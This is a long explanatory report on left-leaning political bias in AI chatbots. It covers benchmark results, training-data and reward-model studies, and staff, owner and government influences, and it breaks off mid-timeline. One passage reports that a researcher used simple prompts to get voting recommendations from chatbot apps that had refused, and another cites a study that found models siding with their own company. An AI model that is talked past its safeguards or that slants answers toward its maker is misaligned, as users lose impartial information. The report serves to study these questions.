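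Neutral answers can also favour existing arrangements, because a reader who hears that a question is complicated has little reason to want change. Hall acknowledges this problem and sees no clean solution. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan, who was more concerned about harm to vulnerable groups, told the Post that neutrality is only one of the values people care about. Google avoids being accused of taking a side on most questions, but still has to decide which questions have two sides worth presenting.

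### Other tests and other rankings

Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, and that nearly 36% contained a factual error. The 90% figure includes both answers with a wrong date and answers that favour one candidate, so it doesn't show how many answers leaned politically, or in which direction.

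*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used role-play to get past the neutral answers models often give. Each of its 20 scenarios has four stages, with increasing pressure to take a stance. In one, a city installs AI cameras to stop muggings, and a privacy group asks the model's character to sue. The cameras then cut crime but wrongly flag the character as a suspect. Three LLM graders rated the answers for ten traits, such as egalitarianism and respect for tradition, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from −100 (right) to 100 (left).

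Seven of the eight models scored on the left, from 25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 39 for Llama. Grok 4.1 averaged −8, which was not statistically different from zero. But its scores varied more between scenarios than any other model's, with a standard deviation of about 31 points, so its average does not reliably predict its answer in any one scenario.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for the Swedish election of September 2026. Each model wrote about 107 policy proposals in 77 kinds of writing task, such as speeches, letters and policy briefs. When the prompt did not call the proposal good or bad, OpenAI's model wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, more than any other model. Grok 4.3, the version the Post had tested, was further right than the others on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2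 (against) to 2 (in favour), it scored 1.2 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other five averaged about zero.

An LLM sorted the Swedish texts, and the researchers had not finished checking its results against human readers' judgments. But only a very large grading error could make the Post's most one-sided model look like the most balanced one. The tests more likely disagree because they used different tasks and covered different countries.

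### Short answers

The rerun of the Post's test shows how much the instructions mattered. Its author removed them in stages, then dropped questions where fewer than 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer or fewer than 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. The table gives the share of purely left-leaning answers.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
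| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt, fringe questions removed | 15.8% | 0% |

Most users don't set a 30-word limit, so the lower figures are probably closer to what they see. The Post also told the models in its prompt not to give "the essay" a title. The word "essay" may have led them to argue for one side, as essay writers often do, though the measured effect was within the margin of error.

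The 30-word limit cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini fitted both sides into 28 of its 30 answers. When GPT-5.5 had room for only one argument, it nearly always kept the left-leaning one, which is evidence of a left lean.

The rerun supports this. Two LLM graders checked the answers for any preference, even when an answer mentioned both sides, and found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. Only 10.5% of GPT-5.5's answers took solidly left-wing positions, so its lean was usually mild. The Post was right about the direction for these two models, but its headline figures make an ordinary answer look more one-sided than it is.

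### Models without their apps

Many of these tests used APIs, which leave out the consumer apps' system prompts and filters. A study published shortly before the November 2026 midterms shows how large the resulting difference can be. Convovo, a research and design studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 races. Convovo let both models search the web and prompted them to name one candidate without hedging.

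When picking a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92%. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so they were not simply picking likely winners.

The percentages leave out refusals, which made up 22% of GPT's answers and 26% of Grok's in the main sample, according to *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026). The consumer apps refused to answer the same question. OpenAI objected that the API therefore doesn't reflect what ChatGPT users see, which is true for users who ask once and accept the refusal. But *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Parikh later used simple prompts to get recommendations from the apps, and that these largely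 matched the earlier results. The apps' safeguards seem to hide the models' preferences without removing them.

Web search may also affect which candidate a chatbot recommends. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. In a follow-up, Convovo switched search off and listed the candidates' names and parties. Grok then refused to choose in all three attempts in 441 of 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Because Convovo changed two things, the follow-up cannot show whether Grok's preference came from its sources. Still, the same model can recommend Republicans in about two thirds of its answers or refuse to choose in most races, depending on how a developer sets it up.

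### Quizzes, ballots and open questions

Barmettler's Swiss study is the clearest example of results that depend on the test used. Its first test of policy views used Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates. Barmettler gave 66 models the Smartvote questions on proposals such as a national minimum wage and compared their answers with those of 184 elected members of parliament. In the second, nine leading models voted on 48 real referendums held between 2021 and 2026, although Gemini refused so often that Barmettler left it out of the main comparison.

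On the questionnaire, the eight models agreed most with the left-wing parties and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. The correlation between how far right a party stood and how much the models agreed with it averaged −0.77, where −1 would mean that agreement fell at every step to the right. On the referendums, the average correlation was +0.34, and most models agreed most with parties in the centre or centre-right. The models agreed more with the Social Democrats than with the Centre party by 4 percentage points on the questionnaire, but more with the Centre by 22 points on the referendums.

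The models appeared left-leaning on the questionnaire but centrist in their votes, and a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted.

Barmettler favours the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious about specific laws. Left-wing parties more often recommend change, so a model that rejects most proposals will agree with them less without becoming more conservative in any other sense. Grok 4.20 fits this explanation well, since it voted yes on only 3 of 48 referendums and rejected progressive and conservative proposals at almost the same rate. Mistral's model behaved similarly, but the other six voted yes about half the time, so general caution doesn't obviously explain their move to the centre.

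Some models may instead have memorized the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the Swiss majority on 97.9% of the referendums, most of which took place before the model existed. If centrist parties are on the winning side more often, a model that repeats past results would look centrist. Memorization could then explain which parties a model agrees with, although Barmettler argues that it could not. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the majority on referendums held after a model's release, but there were too few of these to show whether memorization affected the results.

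The language of the ballot also affected some answers. Mistral's model voted yes on 17% of referendums in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. It refused many of the Romansh ballots, which makes the 82% figure less reliable. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on nearly every vote.

The models rank differently again in long conversations. Vetto tested whether models stayed neutral over 26 to 30 messages with a simulated user. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. Gemini had been the most balanced model in the Post's test, but a model that gives both sides in its first answer can still stop being neutral when a user keeps pushing.

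### What counts as left

Every score depends on someone's judgment of what a neutral answer is. The Post's questions include whether America needs authoritarianism and whether Russia is an ally. A model that rejects authoritarianism is scored as left-leaning, although most Republicans would reject it too. Tariffs are harder to score because many Republicans opposed them before Trump, so an economic argument against them that once sounded conservative now counts as left-leaning.

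The Decoder points out that right-leaning positions on some topics conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model could balance its answer only by weakening the facts. This objection doesn't apply to the Electoral College or single-payer health care, where GPT-5.5 also took the left-leaning side.

The scoring of *PoliticsBench* has a different problem. Khetan and Khetan count "nuanced pragmatism", the habit of weighing competing values, as a left-wing trait and moral certainty as a right-wing one. A model that considers both sides therefore moves left on their scale, even if it reaches no conclusion. Grok scored much higher than Claude for moral certainty, so part of the distance between them may reflect confidence more than politics.

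The researchers also had their graders score an answer written to be balanced, and it came out 15.5 points to the left. Relative to that answer, Claude's score of 25 is only 9.5 points to the left, and Grok's −8 is 23.5 points to the right. The models were also less uniformly left-wing on individual issues than their total scores suggest. Claude opposed a $25 minimum wage, and none of the eight models supported teaching gender theory in elementary schools.

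LLM graders may have this tendency more generally. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often label neutral news articles as left-leaning. A grader that does this would make other models look further left than they are. Hall also found that LLMs' ratings of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. LLMs are more reliable at simple sorting. In the rerun of the Post's test, an LLM gave the same label as the Post's reporter for 178 of 180 answers.

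The political centre also differs between countries. Support for public health care puts a model on the left in the United States, but in Sweden it hardly distinguishes the parties. All six models in the Swedish study were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party, though Grok was almost equally close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences was statistically significant.

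### Who seems to be asking

Timoneda found that some models adjust their answers to a user's stated politics. When Cen and colleagues added phrases such as "I am a Democrat" to election questions in 2024, every model they examined changed its answers to some degree, and Gemini models changed the most. Gemini models were also among the least willing to pick sides on quizzes a year later, so a model that refuses to state a preference can still be influenced by the user's.

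Tests of voting advice can reach different results depending on whether the prompt reveals the user's politics. *LLMs as voting advice machines* simulated users with party loyalties, and no model ever recommended a Republican to a Democrat or vice versa. GPT-5.2 recommended each party in 16.7% of its answers and refused the rest, so by that test it treats the parties equally. Convovo's prompt gave no hint of the user's politics, and a later OpenAI model recommended the Democrat in about 75% of its answers and refused in most of the others. The two tests used different models, but a single model could produce both results if it recommended the user's own party when the prompt revealed it and favored Democrats otherwise.

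Most of these tests sent isolated questions from a user with no history. Regular users' earlier conversations can become part of the context, as Bruinsma noted in Chalmers University of Technology's announcement of the Swedish results, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). A committed conservative and a committed progressive who have used the same chatbot for a year may therefore both get answers that none of these tests recorded.

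## Why does the left lean persist in models built to avoid it?

Testers have found left-leaning answers from the chatbots of Gab and Trump Media, two conservative social media companies that offer them as alternatives to the mainstream ones. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say they want balanced models, and a left lean in their chatbots might mean only that they try less hard than they claim, but that explanation is harder to apply to Gab and Trump Media.

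### Two chatbots for conservatives

According to FCAS, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, told users in a promotional email that no model except Gab's Arya reliably landed on the right-wing side of the Political Compass. Brookings got a similar result in 2025, when Arya was the most conservative of seven chatbots on both axes of the quiz. On Pew's quiz, it fell in the group furthest to the right. Arya rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, while nearly every other chatbot favoured neither party.

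When Brookings repeated its questions, Arya changed its answers to 42.5% of them. It also sometimes garbled the answer options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". Whatever Gab did to make the model choose conservative answers may have damaged its basic competence.

In the Washington Post's test the next year, Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The Post's questions explain part of the gap, since a model that rejects authoritarianism counts as left-leaning. The difference in set-up between the two tests may matter more. Brookings used Gab's own paid product, with whatever instructions Gab gives it, while the Post used an API and supplied a different system prompt. If Arya's conservatism came mainly from Gab's instructions, the Post's test could have removed most of it. Brookings attributed the conservatism to further training instead. If that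 is right, a model trained to pick conservative options on a quiz may still revert to earlier patterns when it writes its own sentences.

Trump Media took a simpler route with Truth Search, which it launched on Truth Social in August 2025. The tool runs on the API of Perplexity, a company whose search engine writes answers with AI. Axios' *Truth Social's Perplexity search comes with Trump-friendly media sources* (2025) compared how Truth Search and Perplexity's public site answered the same seven questions. The answers were mostly similar, but the sources did not overlap. Fox News was the most common source, or the only one, in every Truth Search answer. Perplexity's public site cited Wikipedia, Reddit and NPR, among others.

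Changing Truth Search's sources did little to shift its politics. It scored on the left on both axes of Brookings' test and fell into the "outsider left" group on Pew's quiz. When asked about public funding for independent broadcasters, it cited one article on the subject and others on education, the Chinese Communist Party and Trump at the United Nations. Newstalk ZB's *Too woke for them*, a Washington Post report from the tool's early days, describes it contradicting Trump's claims while linking to conservative outlets. A list of approved websites changes what a model reads before it answers but does not change its training.

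### The politics of training text

Meta and Musk have both blamed internet text for the lean. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, whose training data anyone can inspect. They chose families trained on different datasets, took large random samples of documents from the data, and used two language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

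| Training data | Stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (OLMo 3) | Pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 (OLMo 3) | Late pre-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | Pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | Pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Example replies (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
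| Preference pairs (OLMo 3) | Post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

Most of the text had nothing to do with politics. Among the political documents, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, especially in the post-training data. The labels seem to have undercounted left-leaning documents, although LLM graders sometimes make the opposite error and label neutral text left-wing. On news articles that people had already rated, the two models missed 41% of the left-leaning articles and 25% of the right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

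The team then compared the text with the models' answers. For eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare, they counted the documents that supported or opposed a policy. They also put 239 statements from European voting guides to each model, collecting 2,160 answers to each statement. Across the eight areas, the models' positions correlated strongly with those in their training text (0.88 on average). For OLMo 3, the correlation was already about 0.91 before post-training and afterwards rose only to between 0.93 and 0.96.

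This is better evidence about base models than Rozado had in 2024, when the models' answers were too incoherent to interpret. Ceron and colleagues asked each question in so many ways that they could detect a weak tendency despite the noise, and it was mostly to the left. Pythia was a partial exception. Many of its answers were unusable, and it slightly favoured restricting migration.

The team acknowledges that the correlation doesn't prove that the text caused the lean. All the collections lean the same way, so they can't show how a model trained on balanced text would answer. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) offers a hint from older models. It found pre-trained models in all four quarters of the Political Compass and suggested that newer models may have absorbed the more liberal outlook of web text, which had replaced books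 as the main source.

Training text would explain Truth Search's left lean well, since Trump Media bought access to another company's system. It may explain Arya's too, because a company as small as Gab probably starts from a model that someone else pre-trained.

### Raters and reward models

A company that can't change its training text might still try to correct the lean through its raters. Their rankings reach the chatbot through a reward model, a second model trained to predict them. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three public reward models on 13,855 pairs of statements, each with a left-wing and a right-wing view of the same topic. All three models scored the left-wing statements higher on average.

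Left-wing raters may not fully explain the lean, because a reward model's scores don't reflect only what raters like. Developers make a reward model by further training an existing language model on people's comparisons of responses. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", a reward model built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while one built on Llama preferred versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

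Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to pre-training, and it persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. Love and freedom are not party positions, and each model family mixed values that liberals and conservatives tend to stress. The Llama-based models also ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma-based ones favoured care, loyalty and sanctity. But if a preference for one value can survive reward-model training, a political lean probably can too, and hiring more conservative raters might remove only part of it.

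### Borrowed answers and the stage where stances form

Developers often use other models' replies as examples in supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training. The Decoder suggests that Grok leans left on many topics because xAI trained it on the same data as rival models, or on those models' outputs. Outsiders can't check this, but experiments on smaller models show how it could happen.

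In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tested them repeatedly during training. The test had 550 questions on 11 topics, including "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or neutral.

Some of the models were trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. About 72% of the relevant examples were neutral, and the models became more neutral too. For the smallest Llama model, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all in the first tenth of training. When the team trained the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, it became 15 points more likely to support immigration. Both collections were meant to teach models to follow instructions, not to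 give them views on immigration.

A developer who trains a model on another model's replies can therefore copy its political tendencies without meaning to. The tendency copied in the WildChat experiment was neutrality, so the experiment does not directly show that GPT models pass on a left lean, though the Alpaca result makes this plausible.

Next, the team trained the models on two widely used sets of ranked answers, using three methods. This usually moved the models' stances much less. With one set, no method changed the share of supportive, neutral or opposing answers on abortion by more than 13 points. The team calls the effect minimal, but that seems to understate it for climate change, where one method raised support by 27 points.

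Stances moved so little because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style, so the rankings contained little information about politics. To test this, Bhatia and colleagues made a new set of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer in favour and one against. When the supportive answers ranked higher, one common method, direct preference optimization, raised a model's support for immigration by 53 points. Proximal policy optimization, an older method, hardly changed the model's support because it penalizes the model for departing from its starting point.

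This could help explain why xAI's instructions to its tutors had so little visible effect on the underlying Grok in 2025. If both answers in a comparison have the same slant, a rater can't remove it by choosing between them. But Bhatia and colleagues worked with models of at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and large companies may train quite differently. The team also did not study pre-training. Their findings are compatible with those of Ceron and colleagues if pre-training creates a weak lean that the example replies then strengthen or reduce.

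### Does good behaviour lean left?

Hagendorff's more ambitious explanation is that the lean follows from training models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the qualities companies want in an assistant. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech and exclusion and counteracting old prejudices, all of which liberals tend to stress. Honesty means following the best evidence, and people on the far right more often reject the expert consensus on climate change and vaccines. Companies' rules leave out values that matter more to conservatives, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. Hagendorff concludes that a harmless and honest model must lean left, and that researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against alignment, the effort to make AI follow human values.

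Fulay and colleagues provide the best evidence that training for honesty can contribute to the lean. They trained reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using four sets of everyday, encyclopedic and scientific facts, after removing the political content they found. They trained three sizes of model on each set, and 11 of the 12 models still scored left-wing political statements higher than right-wing ones.

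The pattern across topics fits Hagendorff's account less well. The left lean in these truth-trained models was strongest on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values, and far weaker on climate change, where the scientific consensus is clearest. On taxes and the death penalty, the models preferred right-wing statements. Fulay and colleagues did not find the cause, though they mostly ruled out differences in wording. They built on Pythia models, so the lean may have come partly from pre-training, as the preference for love or freedom did in the reward models that Christian and colleagues studied.

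The most serious problem with Hagendorff's argument is its claim that the lean is necessary. A model can be harmless and honest about the Electoral College without taking a side, because facts alone don't settle the question. Gemini gave both sides in nearly all of its answers to the Post. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* reran that test and found that Claude Opus 4.8 was even-handed in 81% of its answers and endorsed neither side. If Hagendorff were right, these models would have to be less harmless or less honest than GPT-5.5, and neither test gives a reason to think they are.

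Hagendorff answers that real neutrality implies moral relativism or indifference to harm. That is a fair criticism of Gemini's economic argument for wars of conquest. It is less convincing for the minimum wage, where each side says its policy would prevent harm to poor workers. People also disagree about what harm is. Someone who believes a fetus is a person sees abortion as a grave harm, and a model trained on that belief with the same goal of harmlessness would give a conservative answer.

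Hagendorff concedes that a right-wing version of alignment might emphasize community, authority and sacredness, but says current rules do not consider these values. If so, the lean results from rules that companies wrote and can rewrite. Anthropic's November 2025 list of traits for Claude already includes respect for traditional values and institutions. Hagendorff also attributes the lean to post-training rather than internet text, which is hard to reconcile with Ceron and colleagues' results for base models.

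A weaker version of the argument, that training for harmlessness pushes models to the left as a side effect, is more plausible. The essay on the rerun suggests this might happen because the bigotry that models recognize most easily in internet text comes largely from the far right, often next to praise for Trump and links to mainstream Republican websites. A model that learns to avoid the bigotry may also learn to avoid ordinary conservative positions. The essay offers no experiment to support this. It also notes that companies sell the same model around the world, and that in most English-speaking countries even conservatives widely accept public health care.

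### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Rozado moved GPT-3.5 to the right in 2024 with a fairly small amount of partisan text, so developers can change a model's lean. Making a model even-handed is harder, because the developer has to reward balance without rewarding evasion. Phan and colleagues attempted this with Political Consistency Training. They applied it to Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, using topics from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues.

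Half of the training consists of about 500 prompts that ask how good or how bad a left-wing or right-wing position is. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, grades each answer from 0 (a refusal) to 5 (direct and thoughtful help). These grades become rewards from −4 to 2, so the model loses points for hedging, whichever side the user asked for.

The other half uses about 500 open prompts, such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each one, Gemini writes two reference answers, one slanted subtly to the left and one subtly to the right. It then places the trained model's answer on a five-point scale between them and separately grades its helpfulness. The reward is the balance score multiplied by the helpfulness score.

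| Answer to an open prompt | Balance score | Helpfulness score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and informative | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but informative | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted but informative | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Unusable | Any | 0 | 0 |

The training multiplies the scores, so a useless answer earns no points, however balanced it is. If the training added them instead, such an answer could still earn 4 points.

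According to Phan and colleagues, the rewards for balance and helpfulness work only in combination. A model can earn the balance reward by hedging and the helpfulness reward by writing slanted arguments on request, but neither shortcut earns both.

The training raised Qwen's Sentiment Consistency, which measures whether paired answers have a similar tone, from 20.9% to 61.5%. Its Helpfulness Consistency, which measures how fully it helps, rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both scores were higher than any commercial model's in the main comparison. Because GPT-5.5 graded these results, Qwen could not score well just by learning Gemini's preferences. On Anthropic's even-handedness test, which uses quite different prompts, Qwen rose from 82% to 98%.

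A system prompt had a different effect. It made Claude Opus 4.7 treat the two sides more alike, partly by making it less helpful to both. When the team gave the model the instructions on even-handedness from Anthropic's consumer app, its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%.

The method depends on where Gemini places the middle. If its right-wing reference answers are milder than its left-wing ones, the trained model will learn a midpoint that is too far left. The team compared several models before choosing Gemini but did not try references written by people. Nobody has shown that the same 1,000 prompts would work as well on a much larger commercial model or in long conversations.

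Training for equal treatment also left much of Qwen's political lean in place. Phan and colleagues had models choose between US policy proposals, then placed them on a scale with simulated politicians, where Joe Biden was at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7. Qwen moved from −8.1 to −5.0, so a model can evidently become fairer while still leaning left. Grok 4.3 was the only AI model on the Republican side, at +3.0, but it scored 53% for even-handedness when the team gave it Anthropic's test, the lowest result of the models they compared. This suggests that moving a model away from the left doesn't necessarily make it fairer.

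### Persistence and intent

A company can change a few answers quickly. xAI altered Grok's reply about Western civilization overnight, and Trump Media gave Truth Search new sources without retraining anything. But changing how a model handles hundreds of political subjects takes training designed for that purpose and tests of whether it worked. Most of the causes discussed here produce a lean whether or not anyone at the company wants one.

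Gab is the clearest example because its aims are clearly conservative, yet its chatbot Arya still argued mostly from the left in the Post's test. When an OpenAI model argues mostly from the left, its answers alone can't show whether OpenAI wanted the lean, tried and failed to remove it, or gave the problem little attention. Phan and colleagues reduced unequal treatment with only about 1,000 prompts, which makes neglect harder to excuse. But neglect is different from the intentional partisan judgments that Trump's purchasing order prohibits.

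## Do defaults follow business conditions or staff opinion?

Some of the left lean in chatbots' political answers comes from the training data, so companies don't fully control those answers. But companies decide how hard to correct the lean, what rules to write and what to tell the public. The five main explanations for those decisions lead to different predictions.

A chatbot's political defaults might come from the staff. Employees write the rules, choose the example replies and instruct the raters, and they may put their own views into all three without noticing. If so, a chatbot should lean the way its staff vote, and change only slowly as people join and leave. Or the owner might overrule the staff, in which case chatbots should differ in line with their owners' politics and change when an owner complains.

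Business conditions could influence chatbots' political defaults in two ways. Companies that want federal contracts, or fear trouble with the federal government, might adapt to whoever governs, in which case all their chatbots should have shifted to the right after the 2024 election. If companies care more about their users and business customers, who belong to both parties, they should aim for the political center whoever wins.

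Finally, defaults might be mostly a by-product of training. If so, the lean should persist when the owner or government changes, and answers should shift in no consistent direction when a company releases a new model.

### How the staff give

Technology workers' political donations, the best public evidence of what they believe, heavily favour Democrats. Pardes and Burke's *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right* reports that employees of Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta sent 15% of their donations to Republicans in the 2022 midterm campaign. That was a larger share than in the two previous election cycles. Fortune's *Meta donates $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund* (2024) reports that Meta's employees gave $4.7 million in the 2024 cycle, 80% of it to Democrats. Employees of Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave Kamala Harris's campaign more than $2.16 million, almost 40 times what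 they gave Trump, according to Fox Business' *Tech heavyweights and rank-and-file divided on Trump vs Harris*.

*Elon Musk's employees don't share his politics* (Jones, 2024) found that workers at X, Tesla and SpaceX also donated overwhelmingly to Democrats, while Musk spent more than $75 million to elect Trump and other Republicans. xAI's employees donated very little, so the politics of the people who build Grok are largely unknown.

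Since the election, the news outlet Transformer has tracked donations in races where AI policy is an issue. By its count, Google employees gave $274,451, about 93% of it for Democrats. Meta employees gave roughly $102,000 directly to candidates, all but $1,000 of it to Democrats. These sums are not comparable with the 2024 totals, which covered all races, but there is no sign in them that staff followed their executives towards Trump.

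Employees' political donations at OpenAI and Anthropic have more to do with AI safety than with party. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* counts more than $880,000 in donations from Anthropic employees and more than $300,000 from OpenAI employees by the end of March 2026. The candidates who received the most from Anthropic employees were Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, Democrats who wrote state laws on AI safety. But the largest sum Transformer lists from Anthropic employees, $3.15 million, went to Public First, a committee that supports candidates of both parties who favour AI regulation.

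There were also few donors. Those at Anthropic gave more than $12,500 each on average, so the $880,000 came from at most about 70 people. They may not include anyone who writes Claude's political rules.

Still, the staff explanation is plausible. People who mostly vote for Democrats write the rules and examples, and most of the chatbots they build lean left. The lean doesn't have to be intentional. Someone who finds a liberal premise obvious may not notice it in an example answer about rent control, and a colleague with the same politics may miss it too.

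Google is the best counterexample to the claim that defaults follow staff opinion. Its employees' donations favored Harris by almost 40 to 1 in dollars, yet Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers to the Washington Post. Staff opinion may add to the lean, but staff politics are similar across these companies, so it can't explain why GPT-5.5 leans so much more than Gemini. Ceron and colleagues also found a left lean in base models, before anyone had trained them on example replies.

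Accounts from inside the companies could help, but few employees have described how their employers settled on political rules. OpenAI's researchers told Axios that they wanted to be transparent and to help other companies build similar bias tests. That concerns how OpenAI measures bias, not who decided what to aim for. The most detailed inside account is still Business Insider's report on xAI's tutors, who had to follow a training document in their ratings whatever their own opinions.

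### Owners and executives

Musk is the strongest case for the owner explanation. His 2024 donations made him the largest individual political donor in a single US election cycle, and he planned to spend heavily on Republicans again in 2026, according to Axios' *Musk plans massive push for GOP in midterms* (2026). Grok is the only large chatbot that clearly moved right, and several of its changes came within days of his complaints. If xAI's employees have similar politics to those at his other companies, Grok moved away from their views and towards his.

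Grok's makers seem to have influenced how it responds to news about xAI, as well as its politics. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compared how favourably models respond to news stories about their own company and about others. On a scale from −1 (a model always sides against its own company) to 1 (it always sides with it), xAI's models scored 0.15. The paper also cites work by Buyl and colleagues, who found that models' political behaviour partly matches the ideology of their creators. But "creators" can mean the owner or the staff, so this match doesn't show whose views influenced the models.

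The idea that chatbots follow their owners' politics fits poorly outside xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC (a committee that can raise unlimited sums) in the second half of 2025. The following June, GPT-5.5 gave the most one-sidedly left-leaning answers in the Post's test. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed Harris and has given Democrats more than $214,000. But Claude gave purely left-leaning answers about half as often as GPT-5.5.

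OpenAI also has no single leader whose politics a model could copy. Records collected by Citation Needed show that other executives have given to members of both parties. The Brennan Center notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive, gave $3,300 each to the Republican senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn a month before the 2024 election. He has since given $7,000 to Mark Warner, a Democratic senator who introduced an AI safety bill, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Brockman helped fund a committee that spent $6 million against Bores, while 16 OpenAI employees gave Bores $86,000.

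Executives' donations may also be a poor guide to what they believe. Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai all attended Trump's inauguration, and Public Citizen's *Big Tech Embraces Trump* lists a $1 million donation to the inaugural fund beside each name. They probably didn't all come to share Trump's politics in the same few months, but they all ran companies that the new government could help or hurt.

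### What federal business is worth

The agency deals bring in almost no direct revenue. In 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency, while Google charged $0.47 and xAI charged $0.42. The government's arrangement with Meta covers Llama, an open model that anyone can already download.

Defence contracts are larger. In July 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Washington Technology's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025) values them at $200 million, which is the most each company could receive. OpenAI had said a month earlier that its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year, so the full amount would have been about 2% of one year's revenue. For Google's parent, Alphabet, which reported roughly $350 billion in revenue for 2024, it would have been less than 0.1%. The contract could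 have mattered more to xAI, a much smaller business at the time.

On these figures, no large company had a good financial reason to reshape a product used by hundreds of millions of people. But current revenue may understate what the companies hope to gain. Built In's *Why Are So Many Companies Selling AI Products to the U.S. Government* suggests that companies make nearly free offers to get into agencies before competing for bigger contracts. Usage-based pricing has already begun to replace these offers. OpenAI's new agreement charges agencies for what they use, at a discount, and Anthropic offers 40% off its usage prices until January 2029. The General Services Administration (GSA) says its AI agreements have saved the government about $1.4 billion and given roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to these tools. If the GSA measured those savings against normal prices, they roughly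 indicate how large the market could become.

The government can also do far more to an AI company than withhold a contract. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that took its models offline and left it scrambling to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The government delayed the release of OpenAI's latest model. Whatever led to these measures, a company that needs official goodwill to sell its main product has reason to avoid a quarrel over "woke" answers. This is the best argument that government pressure influences defaults, and it holds even if the contracts are small.

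### What the timing shows

If companies were responding to federal requirements, the changes should come after the requirements. Some did and some didn't.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Anthropic starts training Claude for even-handedness, by its own account |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's first Model Spec already asks for both sides |
| November 2024 | Trump wins the election |
| January 2025 | Trump's order on AI leadership calls for systems free from ideological bias |
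| February 2025 | OpenAI publishes the rewritten Model Spec |
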